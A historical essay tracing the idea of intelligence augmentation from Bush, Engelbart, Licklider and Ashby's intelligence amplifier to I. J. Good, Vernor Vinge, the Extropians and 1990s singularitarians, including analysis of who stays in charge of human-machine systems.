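# From Augmenting Human Intellect to Intelligence Amplification: Licklider, Engelbart and the Singularitarians of the 1990s

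## Who the augmentation pioneers and the singularitarians were

Engineers and writers have argued since the 1940s that machines could make people better at thinking, instead of doing the thinking for them. Two groups did much to develop the idea. In the United States in the early 1960s, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the electrical engineer Douglas Engelbart built research programmes on it, at a time when most computer users submitted punched cards and waited for the results. In the 1990s, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and a circle of futurists who argued mostly by e-mail took up an idea that looks similar. Vinge called it intelligence amplification, or IA, and expected that it could lead to minds greater than any human one.

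The two groups had very different aims. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, opens by defining augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* reproduces this definition. Engelbart had in mind diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, with problems that might last twenty minutes or twenty years. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; biologists might improve the human brain; or interfaces might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Vinge thus saw interfaces, Engelbart's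 own field, as one possible way to reach an event after which "the human era will be ended", a line that Bostrom (2005) quotes from the 1993 paper in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*.

### Bush, Licklider and Engelbart

The older line begins with Vannevar Bush, who directed the US government's scientific research during the Second World War. In 1945 he published "As We May Think" in *The Atlantic Monthly*. He argued that scientists were producing results faster than anyone could find them again, and that readers still searched the record much as they had in the days of square-rigged ships. He proposed the memex, an imaginary desk that would store a person's books and papers and let the owner link items in lasting trails. Bush described it in terms of 1940s technology. As Rheingold (1985) points out, the article did not mention the electronic computer, although Bush had built analogue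 computers himself.

Engelbart read the article that same summer, as a twenty-year-old navy radar technician waiting in the Philippines for a ship home. Five years later he had a degree, a steady job at a government aeronautics laboratory in California and a fiancée, and he realised on the drive to work that he had run out of goals. He estimated that he had about five and a half million working minutes left and looked for the way to use them that would most benefit mankind. He decided that people's problems were growing faster than their means of dealing with them, so he could do the most good by improving those means. He knew from radar that a machine could draw on a screen, and he told Rheingold that the picture of a person steering through information with knobs and levers then "all tumbled together in about half an hour".

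It took Engelbart most of a decade to get paid to work on his idea. At Berkeley, where he went for a doctorate in 1951, the engineers told him that nobody would want to interact with a computer. He accepted a job at Hewlett-Packard, then turned it down when he learned that the company had no plans to enter computing. In 1957 he moved to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, where an acquaintance involved in the interviewing advised him to keep his idea to himself because it sounded crazy. Most of this account rests on Engelbart's recollections some thirty years later, but in his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, written while he was still laying the groundwork for his programme, he told Bush that he had met "almost nothing but negative reactions" and that the climate had only recently begun to change. By then the Air Force, with some money from SRI,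 was funding the two-year study that became the 1962 report.

Most computer scientists ignored the report, but Licklider was one of the few who noticed it. He had come to computers from the psychology of hearing, and in 1960 had proposed "man-computer symbiosis", a close partnership in which human and computer each do the thinking they do best. In 1962 he became the first head of the Information Processing Techniques Office at ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The office paid for both time-sharing, which lets many people work interactively on one machine, and artificial intelligence, the attempt to make machines that think on their own. The two programmes shared a budget in the 1960s, and Licklider saw no need to choose between them, though later writers often set them against each other. Robert Taylor, then a research manager at NASA, found some of the earliest money for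 Engelbart's laboratory, and ARPA also became a sponsor.

With that support Engelbart's group built NLS, short for "oN-Line System". Its users wrote and rearranged text on a screen, followed links between documents and worked in a shared store of files. By 1968, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the whole team, including managers and support staff, did its daily work in NLS, from memos and source code to ideas for the next proposal. In December of that year Engelbart showed the system to a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage with a mouse, a device developed in his laboratory, and edited and navigated live while colleagues in Menlo Park joined him by video link. Admirers later named the session "the mother of all demos". It proved that NLS worked for the people who had built it, but it could not test the larger claim that the system made people better at solving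 hard problems.

### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

While Engelbart was building NLS, the British mathematician I. J. Good was thinking about machines that would need no human partner. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

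The first step of this argument is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition. An explosion also requires that each improved machine can find further improvements and that the gains don't shrink so fast that the process stalls. Good thought the explosion would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes the whole sentence but rejects the hope in its proviso, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Bostrom's history quotes the same passage but stops just before the proviso, so a reader who knew Good only from there would not learn that he raised the question of control from the start.

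Good wrote about machines, but his reasoning also applies to people. A person whom technology had made skilled enough at designing minds could set off the same process. Vinge relied on this when he put interfaces and biology on his list, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger writer discussed below, also allowed for it. In *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that most scenarios for a very fast Singularity involve AI, but that one starting from brain-computer interfaces remains conceivable.

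"Singularity" had meant several things by then. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs "could not continue". Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress. The earliest citation for the modern sense in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is a 1983 article by Vinge in the magazine *Omni*. In his 1993 definition, the existence of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called the essence of the matter, means that "our old models must be discarded", since people cannot predict what minds beyond their own will do. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

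Other writers used the term more loosely. The lexicon in More (2001), which credits the word to Vinge, describes a period in which humanity's "self-guided evolutionary development" speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive what comes after it. That definition doesn't include superhuman minds, and it lists nanotechnology and neuroscience alongside AI as causes. Yudkowsky eventually complained that the word had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it. Vinge's sense is the useful one for the history of amplification because it specifies what amplification is supposed to lead to.

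### The Extropians and their mailing list

In the 1990s, much of the discussion of these ideas took place among the Extropians, a movement based in California. Max More, a British philosophy student who had changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving, founded the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. The Extropy Institute followed in 1992, and More later recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students had started it "with no money". "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In More's lexicon, an Extropian is someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. The movement's politics were strongly libertarian at first, but More later softened them. In 1995 the British newspaper The Observer published a profile of More that described brain implants as due "pretty soon".

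Raising intelligence was an early aim of the Extropy Institute. The leaflet in *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists it among the Institute's aims and advertises future magazine articles on how to do it with nutrients, smart drugs and cognitive techniques. The leaflet also uses "technology" broadly, to include psychology and philosophy. Engelbart included methods and training in what he was redesigning, so he could have accepted that breadth, though perhaps not the use of nutrients.

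The Institute's e-mail list, which dates from 1991, mattered more than its conferences. For some years it was open only to members and paying subscribers, and most of the people who wrote to it already knew one another. Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, dates the end of the fee to a little over three years earlier, when the list moved to standard software and many strangers began to join. The list's rules appear in a welcome text that its manager reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996). Subscribers marked their subject lines with labels such as "PHIL:" or "SCI:". The list administrator judged disputes under what the text calls a private legal code, and an adjudicator heard appeals. Messages went into a public archive. Newcomers learned that the list was not for debating the basics, and that anyone who argued for dying a natural death at sixty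 could expect to be refuted and then ignored.

The list's early software was a small experiment in helping people cope with too much text. In *Re: The Importance of Filtering* (1994), its programmer described how subscribers could block authors or threads before the messages reached them. Most users of the filters blocked everything, looked over a list of topics every twelve hours and requested the threads they wanted as a digest. The programmer was replying to a former user's complaint that sending the commands took more effort than pressing "d" to delete, and agreed that this was a known fault.

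Bostrom, who took part in the movement, recalls that the postings varied widely in quality but that the best were well ahead of printed work. He names Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars.

### Where the word "singularitarian" came from

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. The sources agree that he coined it but differ slightly on which opinion he meant it to describe. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes a definition of a singularitarian as someone who *advocates the idea* that technological progress will cause a Singularity. Yudkowsky's 2001 definitions give the original sense as someone who *believes* the concept of a Singularity.

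Yudkowsky used "singularitarian" to describe a commitment. The *Principles* defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and works to that end". Yudkowsky later said, in a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, that he had asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it. He had changed its use before he formally defined it. In April 1999 his *LIST: Singularitarians* announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. He called the Extropians list its parent and passed on complaints that the Extropians list produced too little practical discussion. The new list required approval to join and left philosophy and ethics to the Extropians list.

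Two of the conditions in the *Principles* bear on amplification. One is that the Singularity must happen to humanity as a whole, so someone who wants to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind does not qualify. The other is that greater-than-human intelligence "has to involve a hardware improvement", such as AI, brain surgery or neural interfaces. This excludes new personal philosophies and better working methods for people with unaltered brains, though such methods were a large part of what Engelbart wanted.

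By this strict test, Vinge may not count as a singularitarian. He proposed research that might advance the Singularity, but he also thought the Singularity might cause human extinction, and wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away. The word is also useful in a looser sense that covers Vinge, the Extropians and Yudkowsky together, but this does not imply that they agreed.

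### Three questions about the two groups

The shared abbreviation IA makes the line from the 1960s to the writers of the 1990s look more direct than it may have been. The Doug Engelbart Institute glosses Engelbart's phrase as "Intelligence Augmentation", while Vinge's IA stood for Intelligence Amplification. The Extropians' welcome text of 1996 names "the augmentation of human intelligence" as a common interest, but its reading list, which runs from Richard Dawkins to the roboticist Hans Moravec, includes nothing by Bush, Licklider or Engelbart. The list was meant for beginners, so it proves little about what the regulars had read, but the omission does leave the burden of proof on anyone who claims a direct influence.

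Engelbart used "augment" as a verb meaning to increase what a person could do with a problem. In More's lexicon the word had become a noun, which he credits to a novel by David Brin, for a person whose abilities technology has expanded "beyond the range of natural humans".

The last question is whether the older work supports the claim that amplification, unlike AI, keeps humans in charge. Being in charge means having the power to set the goals, set the criteria for success, and accept or reject the result. A person using NLS clearly had all three powers, but it is much less clear that someone would still have them in the same sense after technology had changed the mind making the choices.

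## Ashby's intelligence amplifier and the idea of amplified selection

When Vinge wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1993, the idea was nearly forty years old. It came from W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, which publishes his journal, lists intelligence amplification among the things he is best known for. Ashby published the argument twice in 1956. He presented it in the last two pages of his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he admitted that it was speculative. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* contains the full argument and a plan for building an amplifier.

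The paper starts from social and economic problems. "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding", Ashby wrote, and the instinctive response is to look for a cleverer leader. But intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared the search for a genius to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves, though the real gain in physical power came much later, from the steam engine. A workman in the 1950s could use a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. The figure is rhetorical, since IQ scores compare people with one another and a score of a million is meaningless, but the comparison with engines caught on. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news item about the paper, likened the device to a bulldozer.

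### Solving a problem as selecting an answer

Ashby began by observing that answers are easy to produce, because any random sequence contains all of them if it is long enough. He took the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has thirteen symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. He then treated each left or right turn of a colliding air molecule as one binary digit, and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce the false variants too. A child doodling equations will likewise write false ones as readily as true ones, and learning mathematics makes the child "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false ones.

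So solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities. This fits puzzles and intelligence tests well, since a child who names an object correctly has picked one word out of all the words they know. It also fits many practical problems, where the task is to find an arrangement that keeps certain quantities within limits. Ashby was more careful about the step from problem-solving to intelligence, writing only that it was "not impossible" that intellectual power is the same thing as "power of appropriate selection". Ashby's *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) makes this claim more boldly and adds that neither brains nor computers can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

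The amount of selection in a choice depends on the number of possibilities. Choosing between two is one bit of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be narrowed down to one. In Ashby's example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

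The last step is to let one selection set off another. A stoker can keep a whole factory turning by shovelling coal, though a medieval engineer might have argued that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. The stoker spends a little energy lifting the coal, and the burning coal supplies the rest. In the same way, a gardener selects only the sieve, which then selects the stones. Ashby concluded that a designer could use a small power of selection to set off a larger one, and so build a machine more selective than the designer.

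### Where the extra bits come from

Suppose that a problem has 1,048,576 possible answers and only one is right. Finding it takes 20 bits, because 1,048,576 is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times. The answers fall into 32 families of 32,768 each, and there are 32 machines, each built to search one family. A person who knows enough to pick the right machine makes a 5-bit selection. The machine divides its family in half, tests which half contains the answer, and repeats with that half until one answer remains, after 15 tests. The person has obtained a 20-bit selection by supplying 5 bits, and the machine's tests have supplied the other 15.

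The other 15 bits came to the machine from the problem itself, through the test results, without passing through the person. The machine's builders also contributed by finding tests that split the family evenly. If each test could rule out only one candidate, the machine would need about 16,000 tests on average.

Ashby's law of requisite variety explains why those 15 bits had to come from somewhere. "Variety" here means the number of different states something can take, or the same number expressed in bits. He imagined a game played on a table. One player, the disturbance, picks a row; the other, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column; and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants the outcome to stay the same whatever the disturbance does. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, the regulator has to change its move every time the disturbance does.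 With nine rows and only three columns it runs out of moves, and at best it can cut the nine possible outcomes to three. Measured in bits, the rule is:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of the regulator's moves

The law is a fact about how one can fill in a table, so no new circuit or material could overturn it. In the made-up example, the rows are the 1,048,576 forms the problem might take, each of which needs a different answer. A person with 32 moves can reduce the 20 bits of uncertainty to 15 at best. A machine that learned nothing about the problem would then have to guess among 32,768 answers.

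Ashby therefore thought that an amplifier works by drawing selection from an outside supply, which he called supplementation, rather than by creating it from nothing. He compared the basic amplifier to a boy who shifts heavy loads by getting his father to do the lifting. A crane designer has to remember that the power comes from elsewhere, but the people loading a ship still gain from the crane. He worked out one such gain for a water bath whose temperature needs correcting a hundred times a day, or 36,500 times a year, at one bit per correction. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the owner gets back about 36 times that much selection in a year, with the bath itself supplying the information about its temperature. The gain depends on repetition, since a thermostat that made only one correction would return far less selection than its design required.

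### A machine that runs until it meets a criterion

Ashby's proposed device has two main parts, coupled so that each affects the other. One is the system to be changed, such as an economy. The other is the solver, which the designer builds so that it can come to rest only when a stated condition holds in the first part. Until then, the solver keeps feeding in changes from a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube. When the condition holds, the solver blocks the source, and the whole device stays in that state. Ashby described the solver as having a power of veto over every state that does not meet the condition.

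Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat. Its four boxes of components disturbed one another through feedback, and it could come to rest only when four needles were steady at the centre of their range. A bystander could set the connections in any way. The machine then tried combinations from a random stock of about 300,000 until the needles settled. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work, and he took this as evidence that a machine can find solutions its designer did not put there. It is good evidence for that modest claim, but people can also work out how to centre four needles, so the homeostat could not show that the method would work on problems too hard for people.

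The proof in the paper has a similar gap. It shows that the condition holds if the coupled system settles, but not that the system will settle. Ashby spent the second half of the paper on how long the search might take. With a thousand components and a hundred possible values for each, trying every combination would take a time "almost beyond thinking", even for a machine that tested a million in each microsecond. If each component could be set separately, only 100,000 trials would be needed, which at one per second would take a little over a day. Whether the search is practical therefore depends on how far a problem can be divided into independent parts. Ashby had reason to believe that social and economic problems often can be, at least for a while, but he conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately.

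In his main illustration of this design, people state what they want, for example a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The solver then looks for an organisation of society that is stable under those conditions, accepting or rejecting each candidate "without further reference to the designer". Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry based on Ashby's account, explains that the designer therefore need not know the range of alternatives. People contribute their intelligence by choosing the criterion and building the machine.

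The people in this design hold the first two of the three powers that make up being in charge, since they set the goal and the criterion of success. The solver holds the third, which is accepting or rejecting the result. Ashby had an argument that giving up this third power should not reduce their control. In the textbook he added a controller to the table game, who names the target and whom the regulator must obey. A better regulator gives the controller more control because it cancels more of the disturbances, and a perfect one cancels them all, so the controller gets exactly the outcome he or she asked for.

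The argument is sound, but it assumes the regulator will obey and gives control only over what the target specifies. A society under permanent curfew might satisfy all three of the conditions above, and the solver would stop there as readily as at any other solution. The design has no step at which a person can reject the answer, so it is doubtful that setting the criterion is enough for control. If the solver works on the real economy, people also have to live through every failed trial. Ashby suggested searching in a model first, but he did so to save time.

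### Sieves, search engines and hired experts

Ashby meant the concept to be broad enough to include a sieve. A gardener who picks one of four meshes makes a 2-bit selection, and the sieve then sorts thousands of stones and crumbs of soil. Few people would call the sieve intelligent, and Ashby's later paper reserves the word for processes that seek a goal and show *high* powers of appropriate selection. A sieve applies one fixed test and can't adjust anything when the result is wrong, so it is better described as amplifying selection than as amplifying intelligence.

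A search engine is a harder case, because its amplification depends on how one counts the user's input. Finding one page among a trillion takes about 40 bits. A query of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to 47 bits, in which case the engine amplifies nothing. But if the user was only hesitating between two queries, the input was one bit and the gain is very large. Ashby knew that his measure worked this way. One of his exercises asks how much design goes into a penny stamp, first as 15,000 dots that can each have any of ten intensities, and then as the design that the Queen chose from three. The first count comes to nearly 50,000 bits and the second to about 1.6. Both are correct, because they refer to different sets of possibilities. A single figure for a device's amplification is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a statement of what the user was choosing between.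 On either count, the engine supplies a link between words and pages that the user lacked. It also returns a list, so the user still makes the final selection, which Ashby's solver would have made alone.

Hiring experts clearly counts as amplification in Ashby's sense. His examples include company directors who appoint a personnel manager to choose the rest of the staff. The directors understand no more about choosing staff than before, and the manager has not become any cleverer. Such amplification increases what a person can get done but may leave the person's own thinking unchanged. Unlike the regulator in the table game, the manager may also have private aims.

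Ashby's concept also does not separate amplification from artificial intelligence. He wanted a machine that would itself solve problems "beyond the human intellect". An introduction printed with a later edition of the paper treats ordinary AI programs as amplifiers, because someone who writes a program to do the selecting has amplified selection. Vinge's contrast between AI and IA does not appear in the work that gave IA its name. Engelbart, who wanted people to do more of the thinking themselves, hesitated over the term before he accepted it.

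### Choosing the question

A different criticism is that selection is only half of intelligence. In *Intelligence*, Krippendorff describes intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and then choose well among the things distinguished. Drawing distinctions is the creative part, and in Krippendorff's view Ashby attended largely to choosing. Intelligence tests have the same bias, because the test writer has already fixed the alternatives. In the social example, someone had to decide to measure unemployment, crime and family income before the solver could start.

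Ashby could reply that this decision was a selection too. He made the same point about the three conditions: how selective they are depends on the other conditions that people "might have named but did not". New ways of framing a problem are no harder to generate at random than new equations, and the skill is again in rejecting the bad ones. A second machine could do that, given a criterion for a good framing.

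The reply is partly right, since people often reach a better question by trying several and discarding most of them. But the second machine needs its own criterion and a set of candidates to select from. Even the air molecules spelled out an identity only because somebody had already chosen a code and an alphabet of 50 signs. Ashby faced a similar regress when he asked where regulators come from, since making a good one is itself an act of regulation. He ended it with natural selection, which needs no designer. Natural selection explains how living things came to have goals, but it does not help a committee decide whether unemployment is the right thing to measure.

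## Licklider's partnership of human and computer, and its expected end

Ashby's solver could start only after people had decided what to ask it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted computers to help with that decision too. He complained that the computers of the day solved only problems that someone had already formulated, and that a program halted when it met an alternative no one had foreseen. He argued that many problems are very hard to think through in advance, and that a person could solve them faster by trial and error if the computer pointed out flaws in the reasoning along the way. He called this "formulative" thinking.

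He also wanted computers to help with thinking that has to keep pace with events. He described a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for the machine to calculate for 47 seconds. The battle is over before the commander gets the result, a sheet of paper twenty feet long, full of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

Licklider wrote that there were many systems of people and machines in 1960 but no man-computer symbioses, so his paper is mostly a proposal.

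### Symbiosis, extended people and extended machines

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology and explained it with the fig tree and the small wasp *Blastophaga*. The tree depends on the wasp as its only pollinator, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon work together as closely, and that the pair would think "as no human brain has ever thought". The comparison is imperfect, since a computer has no needs for a person to meet. In his partnership, the quality of the thinking depends on both the person and the computer.

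Symbiosis differed from two existing arrangements. The first was what J. D. North, writing for a British aircraft maker in 1954, had called "mechanically extended man". The operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machine only extended the arm or the eye, as a crane or a telescope does. Licklider called the opposite case the "humanly extended machine". Its designers tried to automate everything, failed, and hired people to do what the machine could not.

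His main example of an extended machine was SAGE, the US air defence network, in which computers combined radar reports into a picture of the sky. He had advised the laboratory that developed it. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), a history of his plans for ARPA's computing office, quotes his 1958 complaint that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". In 1957 he had drafted a proposal for the Air Force called "The Truly SAGE System", a title Kita takes as a hint that the real SAGE was not wise enough. In the proposed system, scientists and engineers would think with the help of a network of shared computers.

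The three kinds overlap more than their names suggest. Licklider's human partner sets the goals and the criterion, as North's operator does, and fills gaps where the computer has no suitable program, as the SAGE staff did. But unlike North's operator, the partner works with a computer that contributes to the thinking, for example by suggesting a course of action. The partner also leads the work, which the SAGE staff did not.

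### Eighty-five per cent of the time

To argue that such a partnership would be worthwhile, Licklider needed to know how scientists spend their time. He could find no study that timed mental work the way factory engineers time manual work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he therefore tried to record what one "moderately technical person", himself, did during the hours set aside for work. He soon found that he was mainly keeping records, and he gave up the level of detail he had planned.

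Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, decide or learn something. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but he saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

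In a late interview, Licklider added another case (Aspray and Norberg, 1988, *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*). A student had so many graphs that nobody could see them all together. They marked the data points with heavy blobs and spread a hundred or so sheets over the floor of a university building. When they looked down from a mezzanine, the pattern was obvious.

The 85 per cent figure is a weak measurement. Licklider was both the only subject and the observer, and he was drafting his proposal to the Air Force at about the same time. He admitted that the sample was inadequate and hoped that his own pattern was not typical. He published no breakdown of the hours. The figure also depends on where one draws the line between preparing and thinking, because a person plotting points by hand may notice something odd about them. It does suggest that one capable researcher spent a great deal of time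 on chores.

The figure also limits the possible saving. If a computer did all the preparatory work instantly, the remaining 15 per cent would take as long as before, and Licklider could have worked about 6.7 times as fast. No computer of 1960 could come close to this. Much of the preparation consisted of finding information and changing plans in ways that nobody could program beforehand, which Licklider called a severe problem.

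His other finding, which he did not quantify, may matter more. He wrote that, to an embarrassing extent, he had chosen problems by whether the clerical work was feasible rather than by whether he could solve them. Faster plotting would then change which questions scientists ask, as well as how soon they answer them. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had expected interactive computing to multiply productivity by two or three, or even by ten. The higher figure is plausible only if people also choose better problems.

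The amount of research behind the paper is uncertain. Robert Taylor, in the preface to the Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), wrote that it drew on the work of Licklider's group at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the consulting firm where Licklider worked from 1957. Licklider said in 1988 that it didn't come from any particular research project, and traced it to measuring how he spent his time and to the experience with the student's graphs.

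### Who does which part of the thinking

Licklider divided the work between people and computers by what each did well. People are slow and make errors but can change their plans when they learn something new, while the computers he knew were fast and accurate but did only what their programs specified. The table is based on his account of the partnership.

| Part of the work | Human | Computer |
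|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sets them and supplies the motivation, "at least in the early years" | No part |
| Hypotheses | Forms them, asks questions, thinks of mechanisms and models | Answers questions |
| Testing | Indicates roughly which data to use and approves the selection | Turns hypotheses into testable models and checks them against the data |
| Calculation and display | Specifies what to show, or asks for several versions | Simulates, transforms and plots |
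| Evaluation | Defines the criteria and judges what the computer contributes | Makes elementary evaluations where statistics or game theory applies |
| Diagnosis and pattern recognition | Has the leading role | Does as much as is worthwhile, in a secondary role |
| Rare cases and gaps | Deals with them | No part |

Rare cases deserve their own row because together they are not rare. If a control centre faces a thousand possible emergencies, each with a one in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day, its staff can expect one about every ten days. Licklider thought that dealing with such events was already among the operator's most important functions.

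In Licklider's scheme, the human holds all three powers that make up being in charge. Ashby had given his solver the power to accept or reject an answer, and Licklider gave it back to people. But he also expected that in many operations the human and computer contributions would blend until nobody could separate them neatly. In his example, the person and the computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests the action the person was already inclined to take. The person makes the final decision, but it is hard to tell how much the suggestion influenced it.

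Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes Licklider's idea as "AI as a colleague" and Engelbart's as "AI as a tool". The word "colleague" fits the way Licklider wanted people to work with computers, which he compared to thinking with a colleague "whose competence supplements your own" and to sketching with another engineer who was also a lightning calculator. It fits the allocation of authority less well, because the computer proposes no goals and the human judges its contributions.

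### What engineers would have to build

A large computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider's solution was time-sharing. He expected that "thinking centers" combining a library with a shared computer would exist within 10 or 15 years, and he imagined cables linking them into a network.

Memory posed problems of cost and organisation. Storing even a good part of one technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, so Licklider proposed to store mainly numbers and references and leave the rest in books. People also need to find things by half-remembered patterns, and serial search was too slow for that. He liked a scheme by his colleague Edward Fredkin called trie memory, which stores each entry as a path, letter by letter, so that entries beginning with the same letters share the first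 part of the path. Someone who looks for "Egan, J. P." and finds nothing can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

Licklider thought input and output were the least advanced area. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and he knew of no equipment as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both draw, and a large wall display for teams. He also discussed speech, partly because a general could not leave work to learn to type. He thought real-time partnership would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and several organisations were willing to try to build a recogniser for clear dictation within five years.

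Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People tell computers each step to take and in what order, but they usually give one another a goal, a reason for wanting it, and a way to tell when the job is done. Nobody, he observed, leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. Adapting a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he wrote that such travellers keep trying to reduce the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog".

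Licklider saw two ways to let people instruct computers by stating goals. Researchers could write programs that search for their own procedures, as Ashby's solver would have done, but experiments had so far shown only that this was possible in principle. Alternatively, programmers could prepare many short routines that a user could call by name and string together like words in a sentence. He thought the second approach was simpler and likely to work sooner.

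The two methods differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. A user who strings routines together still chooses the steps, although they are larger, while a user who states only a goal lets the machine choose them and has to rely on the goal being well stated and on checking the result. Licklider wanted both methods and did not discuss this difference. He did expect computers eventually to devise procedures for goals that people had stated, so he did not regard planning the steps as permanently human work.

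### The interim and its dates

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems, and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. As evidence he cited Herbert Gelernter's program, which proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He therefore thought it worthwhile to avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

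Licklider expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. The interim thus begins when the partnership does better than people alone, and ends when machines alone do better than the partnership. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Counted from 1960, the interim would begin in about 1965 and end between 1975 and 2465.

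Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, a history of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, calls this "breathtaking uncertainty". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is equally unimpressed by the Air Force date, and suggests in *Licklider 1960* that people say "20 years away" when they have no idea how long something will take.

The date also came from a source closer to Licklider than the paper implies. Kita traces it to a 1958 Air Force special study in which Licklider took part. Licklider himself presented the study's findings on symbiosis that November, when he put the wait at 10 to 20 years. According to the encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, he reused parts of that report in the 1960 paper, including the sentence about military significance. The group's estimate is therefore not an independent check on his view.

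The Air Force group's estimate also did not quite measure what Licklider needed to know, which was how long people would go on adding something to the work of machines. A machine could do a great deal of military problem solving by itself while a person working with the same machine still did better. The group's condition would then be met, but the interim period of partnership would continue. The 1960 paper gives no method for estimating when it would end.

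### Politeness or forecast

Licklider said he made the concession to avoid an argument, which supports the view that it was tactical. He also had to consider money, since the Air Force was the main funder of the work and by 1961 symbiosis was competing with AI and bionics for its attention. Kita says Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical of the three, and argues that he coined the phrase to oppose full automation. Licklider's 1958 talk began with a joke about a president who presses a golden button and hears the computer say it is glad he asked that question. By conceding the distant future to AI, Licklider could claim the next few decades for his own programme without having to prove that thinking machines were impossible.

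Grudin describes Licklider as a psychologist "not convinced by the vision" of the AI researchers he later funded. This fairly describes his doubts about their timing, but it is less convincing as an account of his views on the outcome, because his paper raises no objection in principle to machines that outthink people.

The word "(other)" in Licklider's phrase about AI enthusiasts suggests that he counted himself as one. Kita takes it to mean enthusiasts other than the researchers Licklider had just cited. The first reading fits the grammar better, since Licklider is the person avoiding the argument. It also fits his career. He had taught Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and hired him and another founder, John McCarthy, as consultants. According to Minsky, Licklider also built a machine in the early 1950s that could recognise the word "watermelon" in any sentence, whoever said it.

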